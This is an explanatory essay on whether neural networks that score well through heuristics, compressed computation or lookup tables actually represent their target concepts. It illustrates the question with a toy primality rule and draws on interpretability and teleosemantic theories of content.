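# Whether compressed or heuristic neural network solutions represent the concepts they approximate

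## What it means to approximate a concept

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers supply examples with the right answers instead of writing down the rule they want the network to follow, and a training procedure gradually changes the weights until the network's answers come close to the right ones. The function that gives the right answers, such as "is this number prime?", is called the target function. Trained networks often score well on their targets, but a good score does not show how they compute their answers. A network can score well by using a simple rule that agrees with the target on most inputs, or a rough computation that runs on fewer parts than the full task seems to need. Whether either kind of network represents the concept it approximates is a question for both philosophers of mind and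 researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work inside.

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output for a given input is its activation. The training loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and the training distribution is the population of inputs from which the training examples come.

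The choice of loss can determine what kind of solution a network learns. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a small network to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. When the loss was the average squared error, the network learned half the functions perfectly and did not learn the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well.

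### A worked example: prime numbers

The rule "call n prime if it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5" approximates the concept of a prime number with little computation. It is 93% accurate on the numbers from 1 to 100. Its seven errors are rejecting 2, 3 and 5, which are prime but divisible by themselves, and accepting 1, 49, 77 and 91, which are not prime. For comparison, the table also gives the score for answering "not prime" every time.

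| Range | Errors of the rule | Accuracy of the rule | Share of its "prime" answers that are right | Accuracy of always answering "not prime" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 7 | 93% | 85% | 75% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 104 | 89.6% | 62% | 83.2% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1,443 | 85.6% | 46% | 87.7% |

The rule accepts 8 of every 30 numbers at any range, but primes become rarer as numbers grow. Their share of the first N numbers is roughly 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, a fact that *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) uses in a theoretical treatment of primality as a network's target. Always answering "not prime" therefore becomes more accurate as the range grows, and by 10,000 it is more accurate than the rule, although it involves no arithmetic. Yet it identifies none of the 1,229 primes in that range, while the rule identifies 1,226, so accuracy is a poor measure of closeness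 to a concept when most inputs have the same answer.

The rule is also easy to patch. Adding 7 to the list of divisors and storing the right answers for 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 makes it correct for every number up to 120. It first fails at 121, which is 11 times 11. No test on the numbers 1 to 100 could distinguish the patched rule from a real test for primality. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that success at a task does not reveal how a network carries it out, because many different procedures can produce the same answers.

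Trained networks behave like this on a closely related problem. A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it, and about 60.8% of whole numbers are squarefree. *Studying number theory with deep learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) reports an observation by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg that a standard network will slowly learn to detect divisibility by 4, 9, 25 and so on, and that answering "squarefree" in all other cases is right about 96.7% of the time. More training would probably lead, in Lowry-Duda's paraphrase, to "nearly 100% accuracy and nearly 0% understanding".

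Lowry-Duda then made divisibility by small squares harder to detect by giving small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) only the remainders of n after division by each of the first 100 primes. They still reached 70.64% accuracy. The remainders for 2 and 3 alone were enough for 70.1%. An odd number is squarefree with probability 0.81 and an even one with probability 0.41, so guessing that odd numbers are squarefree and even ones are not should score about 70.3%, which accounts for nearly all of the networks' success. He remarks that other mathematicians kept proposing ways to *compute* the function from the remainders, when the network was only *predicting* it. The Möbius function is harder because, for squarefree numbers, it also depends on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. His networks did no better than chance at predicting this. *On (not)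 learning the Möbius function* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that this is to be expected.

### Three claims that run together

Suppose a network has learned exactly the rule with 2, 3 and 5, and somebody reports that it "has learned the primes". The report could mean any of these:

1. The network's output approximates the target function.
2. Some internal state of the network stands for the target, or for a step in computing it.
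3. The network has the concept in general.

Once someone has chosen a range and a measure, they can settle the claim about output by counting. The claim is fair for the range 1 to 100 but doubtful for 1 to 10,000.

The claim about internal states needs two more terms, which Williams and colleagues take from philosophy. A vehicle is the thing inside the system that represents something, such as a neuron's activation or a pattern across many neurons, and its content is what it represents. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) use "internal state" as a neutral term for something researchers can measure that may or may not represent anything. Our network might have three inner neurons, active when n is divisible by 2, by 3 and by 5 respectively, and an output neuron that is active when none of them is. The activation of the neuron for 3 would be a vehicle, and its content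 would plausibly be "n is divisible by 3". Dividing by 3 is a step in the ordinary way of testing for primes, so the network can represent a step towards the target even if nothing in it represents "prime".

The output neuron's content is harder to determine. One can interpret it as "prime", in which case it misrepresents 49, or equally as "not divisible by 2, 3 or 5", in which case it classifies 49 and every other number correctly. The neuron behaves the same on both readings, so choosing between them requires a theory of what gives a vehicle its content.

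*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a common practical criterion, on which a neuron represents a concept if its activation successfully classifies that concept. By that standard, our output neuron represents "prime" on 1 to 100, but this makes the claim about internal states the same as the claim about output. The criterion also doesn't test whether the network uses the information. Baker and colleagues stress that a state can carry information about something, even in an easily readable form, without the rest of the system using it.

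For the claim about having the concept in general, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a useful case. A child sees two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the shapes stand in the same relation as the faces: both pairs alike, or both pairs different. The child succeeds. The experimenter then swaps the faces for arrows pointing up or down. If the child can tell up from down and still fails, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the child's internal vehicle does not represent sameness in general, but at best sameness within some limited domain. With primes, the equivalent would be larger numbers, numbers spelled out in words, or the question whether 91 chairs can stand in several equal rows of more than one chair. (They can, in 7 rows of 13.)

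### Heuristics, compressed solutions and lookup tables

The rule with 2, 3 and 5 is a heuristic. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, use the word for cues that predict the answer without fully implementing the correct rule. When comparing lengths, "pick the larger numeral" is such a cue. It works for many pairs but fails for 110 cm and 1.2 m. A model can also combine many heuristics. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found neurons in language models that each respond to one numerical pattern, such as subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raise the score of the matching answers. Together, many such neurons produce "158" for 226 − 68. They call this a bag of heuristics and distinguish it from both a general algorithm and memorised sums.

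Testing every number up to 1,000 for primality by division takes eleven divisors, the primes from 2 to 31. The heuristic keeps three of these tests and drops eight. A compressed solution would keep all eleven but run them on, say, six neurons, with each neuron contributing to several tests. This could work tolerably well because no number up to 1,000 has more than four different prime factors, so few tests come out positive at once. But a positive result on one test would interfere with others that share its neurons. The resulting errors depend on which tests share neurons and can be small and spread over all the tests, whereas the heuristic's errors fall on particular numbers for a reason that is easy to state.

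The term "compressed computation" comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced a network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's apparent success to an accident of its design, which mixed other inputs into the answers it was learning to produce. Without the mixing, the network did no better than one that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the other 50. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on fourth powers of the error has no such mixing, so it is the safer example of a compressed solution.

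A lookup table stores an answer for each input. A table for the numbers up to 1,000 has a thousand entries, does no division, and has no entry for 1,001. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe a program that predicts the board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. If they are right, even flawless output does not establish that a system represents a concept internally. Real networks may well be mixtures, and Li and colleagues think it possible that many combine an internal model of their subject with assorted heuristics.

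### Looking inside the network

Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from output alone, so they examine the network's activations, mainly with two tools. One is the probe, a simple, usually linear, model trained to predict some property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about that property. A probe for "prime" trained on the three inner neurons of our imagined network would reach 93% accuracy on the numbers 1 to 100, even though the network only checks three divisors.

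An interchange intervention tests what an activation does. The researcher records part of a network's activity on one input, then substitutes it for the corresponding activity while the network processes another input. Suppose a network correctly labels 97 as prime, and the hypothesis is that one of its neurons detects divisibility by 3. The researcher runs the network on 97 but sets that neuron's activation to the value it had on 9. If the hypothesis is right, the output should switch to "not prime".

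Many such tests together can support the claim that a simpler causal model describes what the network does. This relationship, called causal abstraction, holds when researchers can map the model's variables onto parts of the network so that corresponding changes to the model and the network have corresponding effects. A model with three yes-or-no variables, for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, fits our network, but a model of full primality testing also needs a variable for divisibility by 7, and no part of the network corresponds to that variable.

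### Inputs nobody has tested

In practice, this question matters for predicting what a system will do. Li and colleagues observe that the dispute is often less about how well a system performs on given inputs than about whether that performance will carry over beyond the current test distribution. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about explanation, noting that people see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do in other settings or after further training.

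Two networks can both score 100% on the numbers 1 to 100 even if one follows the patched rule, with four divisors and five stored answers, and the other divides by every prime up to the square root of n. An evaluator who sees only these scores has no reason to expect the networks to differ. Someone who knows how the first one works can list its mistakes without running it: 121, 143, 169, 187, and every later composite number with no prime factor below 11.

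## The view that an imperfect solution represents its target

If we call the network's answer for 121 a mistake, we are judging it by the concept of a prime rather than by the rule it follows. Those who think the network represents primes, though imperfectly, can point to how people ordinarily explain errors. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, recalls that his three-year-old daughter called the first tiger she saw a big kitty. The natural explanation is that she had a concept of cats and thought the tiger looked like one. If her concept had covered both cats and tigers, she would not have made a mistake.

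The same reasoning applies to networks. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) imagines that the language model BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation can be true only if some state inside BERT represents parts of speech and can represent the wrong one.

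### Harding's three criteria

Harding takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input, for a given task, if:

1. the pattern carries information about the property;
2. the system uses that information to perform the task;
3. the pattern can misrepresent the property.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition, and devises an experimental test for each. We can apply them to the network that checks divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, whose task is to label the numbers from 1 to 100 as prime or not prime.

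A network passes the test for information if a probe can predict the property from its activations. Without the activations of the three inner neurons, the uncertainty about whether a number in this range is prime is 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Knowing the activations reduces the uncertainty to 0.32 bits, so the network passes.

To test whether the network uses information about primality, a researcher alters the activations so that probes can no longer detect whether the number is prime, then checks whether the network's answers get worse. Setting each of the three neurons to its average value would make the network give every number the same answer, reducing its accuracy from 93% to at most 75%.

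To test for misrepresentation, the researcher instead takes an input that the network gets wrong, such as 49, alters the activations until the probes read "not prime", and checks whether the answer improves. Switching on the neuron for 3 has this effect.

However, Harding adds a condition to the second and third tests that the intervention must not change the information about other properties. Otherwise, a researcher who means to change one property may also change another and attribute the effect to the wrong one. Switching on the neuron for 3 makes the network correctly classify 49 as not prime, but only by making it wrongly treat 49 as divisible by 3. Researchers can't enforce this condition strictly, because even a perfect primality test carries information about primes by carrying information about divisors, and Harding expects them to relax it. Still, every correction about primes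 in this network introduces an error about divisors.

If the compressed network with eleven tests on six neurons accepts 49 as prime because interference has hidden the positive result for 7, restoring that result would correct the network's errors about both the divisors of 49 and whether 49 is prime. It is therefore much more natural to say that this network misrepresented 49 than to say the same of the heuristic.

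Philosophers disagree about whether to include the third criterion, that misrepresentation must be possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. Without it, an imperfect network qualifies more easily, but the view loses its main attraction, its ability to make sense of errors. Keeping the criterion requires a standard for when a state counts as wrong. Baker and colleagues argue that information alone cannot be wrong, and that misrepresentation becomes possible only when one assumes a task or a format in which the information has to be usable.

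### Content from function

A heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping. Similarly, according to teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it. In organisms, this function usually comes from natural selection.

Fred Dretske's version relies on learning. As Buckner explains it, an animal has many internal states that correlate with things in its surroundings. When one of them correlates with something that matters for reward, such as food, reinforcement learning gives that state control over behaviour. The state acquires the function of indicating food because it gained this control by correlating with food. If it later responds to something inedible, it misrepresents that thing as food.

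Nicholas Shea gives a more general account, in which representations are internal states that have exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in internal processes to serve some task or function. He says both natural selection and learning can stabilise such arrangements.

This matters for artificial systems, which have no evolutionary history of the usual kind. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses the thought experiment of Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person created when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no history, so on the classical theories his states have no content. Shea accepts that they have none at first, but thinks they can acquire it as Swampman learns from feedback. Landau and Keren suggest that AI models could acquire content in a similar way.

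Early in the prime network's training, one neuron might happen to respond slightly more strongly to multiples of 3. Apart from 3 itself, these are never prime, so the loss falls if the neuron's activity lowers the score for "prime". Training would strengthen this effect and sharpen the neuron's response to multiples of 3, because both changes reduce the loss. The neuron would then have its role in the network because it indicates divisibility by 3. Training also shapes the output neuron, by comparing its activity with labels that mark the primes. If this gives the output neuron the function of indicating primes, it fails to perform that function when it responds to 49.

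This account avoids a problem for simpler theories, on which a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists the general objection that these theories do not work for mathematical relations. A number's being prime does not cause anything in a network, which receives only digits. But the network's activity can correlate with whether the number is prime, and training responds to correlations.

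Harding notes that functions are also easier to identify in machine learning than in biology, because engineers train networks on an explicit objective. This holds for a network trained only to label primes. But language models first learn to predict text and then train further on different objectives, so it is less clear which tasks give their internal states a function.

### What counts as a world model

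Li and colleagues instead give a definition that does not depend on the network's history. It specifies when a network's internal state contains a "world model", a simplified description of whatever produced the input. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room, and the world model might be the robot's state on a floor plan of it. The table applies the several parts of the definition to the prime network.

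| Part of the definition | In the prime network |
|---|---|
| The world, W | The whole numbers from 1 to 100 |
| The observation function, α | Writing a number w in digits, which are the network's input |
| The first part of the network, f₁ | The computation from the digits to the three inner neurons |
| The internal state, Z | The activations of those neurons |
| The second part of the network, f₂ | The computation from those neurons to the answer |
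| The model, M | A simplified description of each number, such as "prime" or "not prime" |
| The modelling function, φ | The correct description of w |
| The readout, g | The description that a probe reads off the activations |

There are two routes from a number to its description. One applies φ directly. The other writes the number in digits, runs the first part of the network and reads off the result. The internal state contains the model if both routes always lead to the same description:

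φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Mathematicians draw such routes as a diagram of arrows and say that the diagram commutes when they agree.

If M specifies whether each number is divisible by 2, by 3 and by 5, the routes agree for all 100 numbers. If M specifies only whether each number is prime, they disagree for seven, including 49. Applied strictly, the definition therefore implies that the network contains a model of divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 but not of primality.

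Without further restrictions, almost anything would satisfy the equation. For example, a sufficiently complicated readout could test a number for primality even if the activations merely copied its digits. Li and colleagues therefore require both φ and g to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher chooses in advance. For g, these are usually linear functions. For φ, they can be descriptions that a person can understand when the world is too messy to describe mathematically.

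They then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as *learned* only if no comparably simple function could read it directly off the input. Suppose the prime network has a separate input for each possible digit in each place. A linear probe on these inputs can detect divisibility by 2 and 5, since the last digit determines both, so the neurons for 2 and 5 don't count as learned. The neuron for 3 meets the condition, because divisibility by 3 depends on the sum of the digits, which no linear probe on the inputs can test. Language models contain linear representations of geography, but simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of such facts. Li and colleagues say that more work would be needed to show that the language models had learned their representations in this sense.

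A second condition, called *emergent*, excludes models that a simple function could compute from the network's output. A network trained to answer "prime" or "not prime" does not meet this condition for primality, since the task itself requires that information. It does meet the condition for divisibility by 3, because the answer "not prime" does not show which number divides the input.

The last condition is that the model be *causal*, because with enough neurons, some linear readout will pick out an aspect of the world that the rest of the network does not use. A model is causally complete if it determines the whole output, as the three facts about divisors do in our network. Li and colleagues expect this to be rare, so they also define a weaker version, in which the model determines only some aspect of the output. Their example is a single neuron in a network that Radford and colleagues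 trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Fixing the neuron at one value made the network write positive text and fixing it at another made the text negative, so the neuron determined the tone but not the next character.

### How much an approximate fit shows

Few networks compute anything exactly. In an appendix, Li and colleagues say that their definition of a world model still applies when its equation holds to a good approximation, and that what counts as good depends on the context. They mention researchers who claimed to have found a world model in a language model because their readouts did much better than chance, though they were far from perfect. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable evidence that the network does more than memorise superficial statistics. But because the network may also use heuristics, they conclude that an approximate fit is evidence for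 a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour. They cite a network trained on the board game Othello as an example.

On this reading, the prime network has a partial model of primality. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because the definition has no rule for choosing between models when more than one fits. A researcher who accepts the approximate fit to "prime" must also accept the exact fit to divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, and the divisibility model explains everything the prime model does as well as the network's errors.

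Li and colleagues also allow a world model to be *local*, meaning that it holds only for part of the world. They introduced this idea for general-purpose systems, which may use a given model only in some contexts, and they suspect that such systems have local models at best. By this definition, our network has an exact local model of primality between 6 and 48, where it classifies every number correctly. But the network applies the same rule at 49, where the rule fails. A researcher who chooses the range after seeing where the errors are could credit almost any heuristic with a local model of its target.

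### Does training select the target?

The main objection to the view concerns the idea that training gives a state its function. Training adjusts weights only in response to the loss on the training examples. On the numbers from 1 to 100, a network that follows the patched rule can have the same loss on every example as one that tests for primality properly. If training selects for whatever lowers the loss, it selects for both networks equally, so the training history gives no reason to say that the output neuron has the function of indicating primes.

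Buckner raises a similar objection to Dretske's theory. If a state must correlate perfectly with its content during learning, the output neuron of the unpatched network represents the heuristic, because it correlates perfectly with "not divisible by 2, 3 or 5", while only 22 of the 26 numbers it accepts are prime. In the patched network, the output neuron correlates perfectly with both the rule and the target, so the theory does not determine which one it represents. If a looser correlation is enough, "prime" qualifies, but so do many other properties, which is one form of the disjunction problem. Buckner's own example is a bird's internal state that correlates to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks. Reinforcement learning is sensitive only to how well each of these predicts reward.

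The objection is weaker when the heuristic makes errors in training. The unpatched network gets seven training examples wrong, and each error changes the weights in a direction that makes the right answer more likely, so it is fair to say that training was pushing the network towards the labels. But the network could also correct these errors by storing the right answers for the seven exceptions, so this does not show that training was pushing it towards primality in general.

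One could reply that the output neuron's function is to detect primes because the engineers designed it to do so. This does determine what the neuron represents. But two engineers could train identical networks on identical data, one intending to detect primes and the other intending to detect numbers that pass the patched rule. The networks would then represent different things but behave identically on every input, so knowing what they represent would not help predict what either does with 121.

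Geiger and colleagues consider a different reply, based on simplicity. They imagine a network that closely follows a simple model of judging whether two pairs are alike, but treats one unequal pair as equal. A more complicated model that copies this error would fit the network perfectly. They suggest that the simpler model may still explain more and lead to better predictions, in which case the network misrepresents that pair. This is a good argument when the errors are isolated and have no common explanation, as they may be in a compressed solution. It supports the opposite conclusion about the prime heuristic, because three divisibility tests are simpler than a full primality test and also fit the network better.

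### Forward-looking content and frozen weights

Buckner's own solution bases content on future learning instead of past learning. On his theory, a representation's content is whatever property error correction would make it better at indicating in the system's environment, "if it is revised at all". His daughter's concept was about cats even while she applied it to a tiger, because she could be expected to learn the difference. A representation can have this content before learning finishes, as long as it is close enough to a stable solution that further corrections will tend to move it there.

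This gives the claim that an imperfect network represents its target a definite meaning. If continued training would lead our network to test for more divisors, then its present state is an early version of a primality test, and classifying 49 as prime is a mistake by the standard of that test. Whether training would do this depends on which numbers the network sees. If it sees only numbers up to 100, the patched rule produces no errors that would lead it to test more divisors. If it sees numbers up to 1,000, errors such as 121 can lead it to test for every prime up to 31. It would still misclassify 1,369, which is 37 times 37. Whatever the range, training corrects only the errors within it, so it cannot favour primality over a rule that works only within that range.

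Buckner also restricts the theory to systems that detect their own errors. He excludes supervised learning, in which an outside source supplies the right answer, because the source would then determine what counts as right, which a theory of content is supposed to explain. That rules out the prime network, which learns from labels. A language model is a better candidate because, during its initial training, it predicts the next piece of text and the text itself shows whether it was right.

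The theory is hard to apply to a model whose weights are frozen, as they usually are once developers release it. The phrase "if it is revised at all" suggests that content depends on what further training would do, even if none takes place. But Buckner denies that a frog has forward-looking content if it cannot learn from repeated evidence that its targets are not flies. At most it has a simpler kind, closer to "small, dark, moving speck" than to "fly". He cites work by Karen Neander, a philosopher who wrote on teleosemantics, arguing that frogs respond inflexibly to artificial lures. A frozen network that will accept 49 every time it runs seems to be in the frog's position, and the corresponding simpler content would be "not divisible by 2, 3 or 5".

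The stricter reading has an odd consequence. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a partly trained model, freezes one and keeps training the other. At the moment of copying, the two have identical weights and activations, yet only the second would have the ambitious content. Defenders of teleosemantics may not mind, since they already accept that Swampman differs in content from the person he duplicates. The looser reading avoids this consequence, but the content then describes a network that further training would produce. A user who wants to know how the frozen copy will treat 121 has to look at the rule it follows now.

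A model with frozen weights can still be corrected in some ways. If a user points out to a language model that 91 is 7 times 13, the model might then check whether numbers are divisible by 7 for the rest of the conversation. Harding leaves open whether learning from the text a model is given counts as a process that can establish functions. If it does, a frozen language model could meet Buckner's requirement within a conversation, although the correction would not carry over to the next conversation.

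## The view that it represents only the heuristic

Others hold that an internal state represents whatever it tracks, regardless of what the engineers intended or what further training would do. On this view, the prime network correctly accepted 49, and whoever took its output neuron to mean "prime" was mistaken.

### A model that fits exactly

The main argument for this view comes from Geiger and colleagues' case of a network that fits a simple model, M, except for one error. A more complicated model, M\*, copies that error. Since M\* matches the network everywhere, the network strictly speaking implements M\* and not M, and the answer that looked like an error under M is the correct output of M\*.

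For the prime network, M is a test for primality and M\* is the rule with 2, 3 and 5. M\* fits both the network's answers and its internal parts better than M does.

Geiger and colleagues mention two reasons why M might still be the better explanation. One is simplicity, though in the case of the primes M\* is simpler. The other is that the network may belong to a larger system that treats the odd answer as an error. If the system tends to correct such errors, M describes an ideal that the corrections move the network towards.

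Whether the second reason applies to the prime network depends on how the network is used. If someone factors every number it accepts and retrains it after each error, the retraining pushes it towards accepting only primes. But software that searches for large primes usually divides each candidate by small primes first, which quickly eliminates most of them, and runs a slower test on the rest. If the network replaced the division step, accepting 49 would not be an error, because the slower test is there to catch such numbers. In that system, M\* describes both what the network does and what it is for.

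### The disjunction problem

Letting M\* absorb the errors raises what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren describe. If a mental state represents whatever causes it, and a horse in poor light triggers the same brain state as a dog, it is unclear why that state represents dogs and not "dog or horse in poor light". If it represents the latter, the person who sees the horse has made no mistake. Fodor thought that any good theory of content had to solve this problem. A similar difficulty concerns where in the causal chain the content lies, since the dog affects the brain only through reflected light and an image on the retina.

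Defenders of the heuristic view can accept the disjunction with little difficulty in the case of the prime network. For numbers up to 100, the output neuron's content would be "a prime other than 2, 3 and 5, or else 1, 49, 77 or 91". A shorter and seemingly less contrived description of the same numbers is that they share no prime factor with 30. This description explains why 1, 49, 77 and 91 are grouped with the primes, and it predicts that the next composite numbers the network will accept are 119, 121 and 133. Perhaps "dog or horse in poor light" also has a plainer equivalent, such as "large four-legged outline".

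This reply works only if the errors have something in common. Suppose the compressed network, which runs eleven tests on six neurons, wrongly accepts a few unrelated numbers because of interference. There may then be no short description that covers both these numbers and the primes, in which case the disjunction is still a list of exceptions.

Researchers who look for concepts in real networks face the same problem. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) discusses a method for finding a direction in a network's activations that separates images containing a concept from images without it, and then testing whether moving the activations along that direction changes the network's predictions. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the images, a direction that seems to stand for "basketball" could just as well stand for "orange". Images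 of white basketballs and orange traffic cones would help to separate the two, but researchers would have to think of including them.

The problem may also get worse as models grow. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more accidental correlations between their activations and any property a researcher looks for. A defender who says that a state represents what it tracks therefore can't count every property that correlates with it, and has to show which of them the network uses.

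### Proxies for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, agrees that networks lack the concepts they seem to have, but he doubts that their internal states have any content at all. He uses a deliberately modest definition, on which a concept is a fairly stable but revisable representation that its owner can combine with others. A parrot named Alex met this standard, since he could answer questions about whether objects matched in colour or shape, including objects he had never seen before.

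According to Boge, networks instead have functional concept proxies. An internal state is a functional proxy for a concept, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal roles as the concept in all of those tasks but not in at least one task outside the set. For example, the prime network's output neuron is a proxy for "prime" relative to labelling the numbers from 6 to 48. A proxy need not be a poor substitute, since networks may also pick up useful patterns for which scientists have no concept yet.

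Part of Boge's evidence comes from a study of image generators by Bau and colleagues. When they switched off units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from the generated pictures, so those units played a causal role that a concept of trees might play. But other units produced vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges, and switching those off improved the pictures. Boge argues that nobody with a concept of a bed would connect beds with smudges, and that the network had only learned which pixels go together. This argument is not very convincing. Since removing the smudges improved the pictures, they may be a fault in how the network draws beds, and a network could draw beds badly and still have a concept of a bed.

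In a second example, from particle physics, Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognise simulated events that involved a new particle. They did not give it the particle's mass, which physicists calculate from other measurements. Yet when they reweighted the data so that the mass no longer distinguished these events from others, the network did no better than guessing. (In one of their two simulations, they also had to remove information about the angles at which particles scattered.) The network had evidently been using information about mass. Boge nevertheless denies that it had the concept of mass, because it had no concepts of particles, scattering or decay to connect it with.

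By that standard, a network that identified primes perfectly would also lack the concept of a prime, since it wouldn't know what a factor or a row of chairs is. The argument is about whether a network has concepts at all. It applies equally to heuristics and exact solutions, so it gives no reason to prefer "not divisible by 2, 3 or 5" to "prime" as the content of the output neuron. His evidence also comes mostly from networks trained for a single task, and he expects that attributing concepts to systems that handle several kinds of input will become easier to defend.

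Boge also considers the reply that networks have concepts that are alien to us. Adding barely visible noise to a picture of a panda can make a classifier label it a gibbon. Boge compares this to a police officer who fails to recognise a wanted man because he has put on a little make-up. We would hardly explain the officer's mistake by saying he has alien concepts. Freiesleben interprets such cases differently. He cites work by Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right label but that people don't use, such as the typical texture of sweaters. If so, the network is tracking something real, and defenders of the heuristic view can say that it represents those patterns.

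### Freiesleben's two tests

Freiesleben proposes two tests for whether part of a network represents a human concept. First, the part must become active when the network receives instances of the concept. Second, removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. These tests resemble Harding's criteria of information and use. However, Freiesleben means "represents" in the sense that the letter m represents mass in Newton's law of gravity. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) also distinguishes this relational sense from the functional sense people use when they call patterns of activity in brains and networks "representations".

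Freiesleben applies the tests to an earlier study by Bau and colleagues, which looked for single units that detect concepts in images. They compared the area of an image where a unit was active with the area that people had labelled with a concept such as "airplane". They scored each match by dividing the overlap by the total area the two covered. A unit counted as a detector if it scored above 4%, and even the best examples they showed reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the affected classes by only about 8% on average, though the loss reached 50% in one case. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some other concepts, but that they do not store them in single units.

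We can calculate the same score for the prime network. Up to 100, there are 25 primes, and the output neuron is active for 26 numbers, 22 of which are prime. The combined set has 29 members, so the neuron scores 22/29, or 76%, for "prime", far higher than any of the image units. It also passes the second test, because removing it would destroy the network's ability to label primes. But it scores 100% for "shares no prime factor with 30", and passes the second test for that concept too. A researcher who tested only for "prime" would report a success and might never discover the better description.

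The tests therefore support the heuristic view only when researchers compare the target with the right alternative. Freiesleben does not require a perfect match. He notes that models usually represent things only approximately, and that a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has learned addition to some degree. His doubts about single units don't count against compressed solutions as such, since his definition allows a combination of parts to represent something.

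### Two networks that draw the same skull

The argument about M and M\* begins with errors in the output. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that have no such errors, because their outputs are effectively identical on every input. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces a single picture, in this case of a skull.

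The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then produced the next generation by changing the networks' weights and occasionally adding neurons and connections. The site set no target. Symmetry and a rough face appeared among the skull's ancestors long before anything that looked like a skull.

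To obtain the second network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the first in a standard layered form without changing what it computed. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it to reproduce the picture, using stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error.

Because the input is a position, each neuron's activations also form a picture, so we can easily see how the networks build up the skull. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network contains irregular patterns, and the two sides become symmetric only at the output layer.

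Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. They call the trained network's skull an "imposter" and describe the network's representation as fractured, because it splits one regularity into separate pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other.

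Kumar and colleagues also looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions, because the trained network might have orderly features that are each spread over many neurons. This is a serious possibility, since a compressed solution would look disordered to someone who inspected one neuron at a time. The trained network still looked disordered in these tests, while the Picbreeder skull continued to vary in meaningful ways.

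A prime network could be fractured too. Instead of one neuron for divisibility by 3, it could have four, for multiples of 3 that end in 1, 3, 7 and 9. (The neurons for 2 and 5 already cover the other endings.) Its answers would be the same, but disabling the neuron for numbers ending in 7 would affect 27 and 57 but not 21 or 33. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent in everything researchers observe and still differ under intervention. On the heuristic view, each of the four neurons represents something narrower than divisibility by 3, such as "divisible by 3 and ending in 7".

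The skulls support the heuristic view by showing that a network can produce a regularity perfectly without representing it as a single thing. The pictures of the neurons are the best evidence for this. The experiments that change the weights create a different network, so they bear more on what the original network could easily learn next, which is the main concern of Kumar and colleagues, than on what it represents now.

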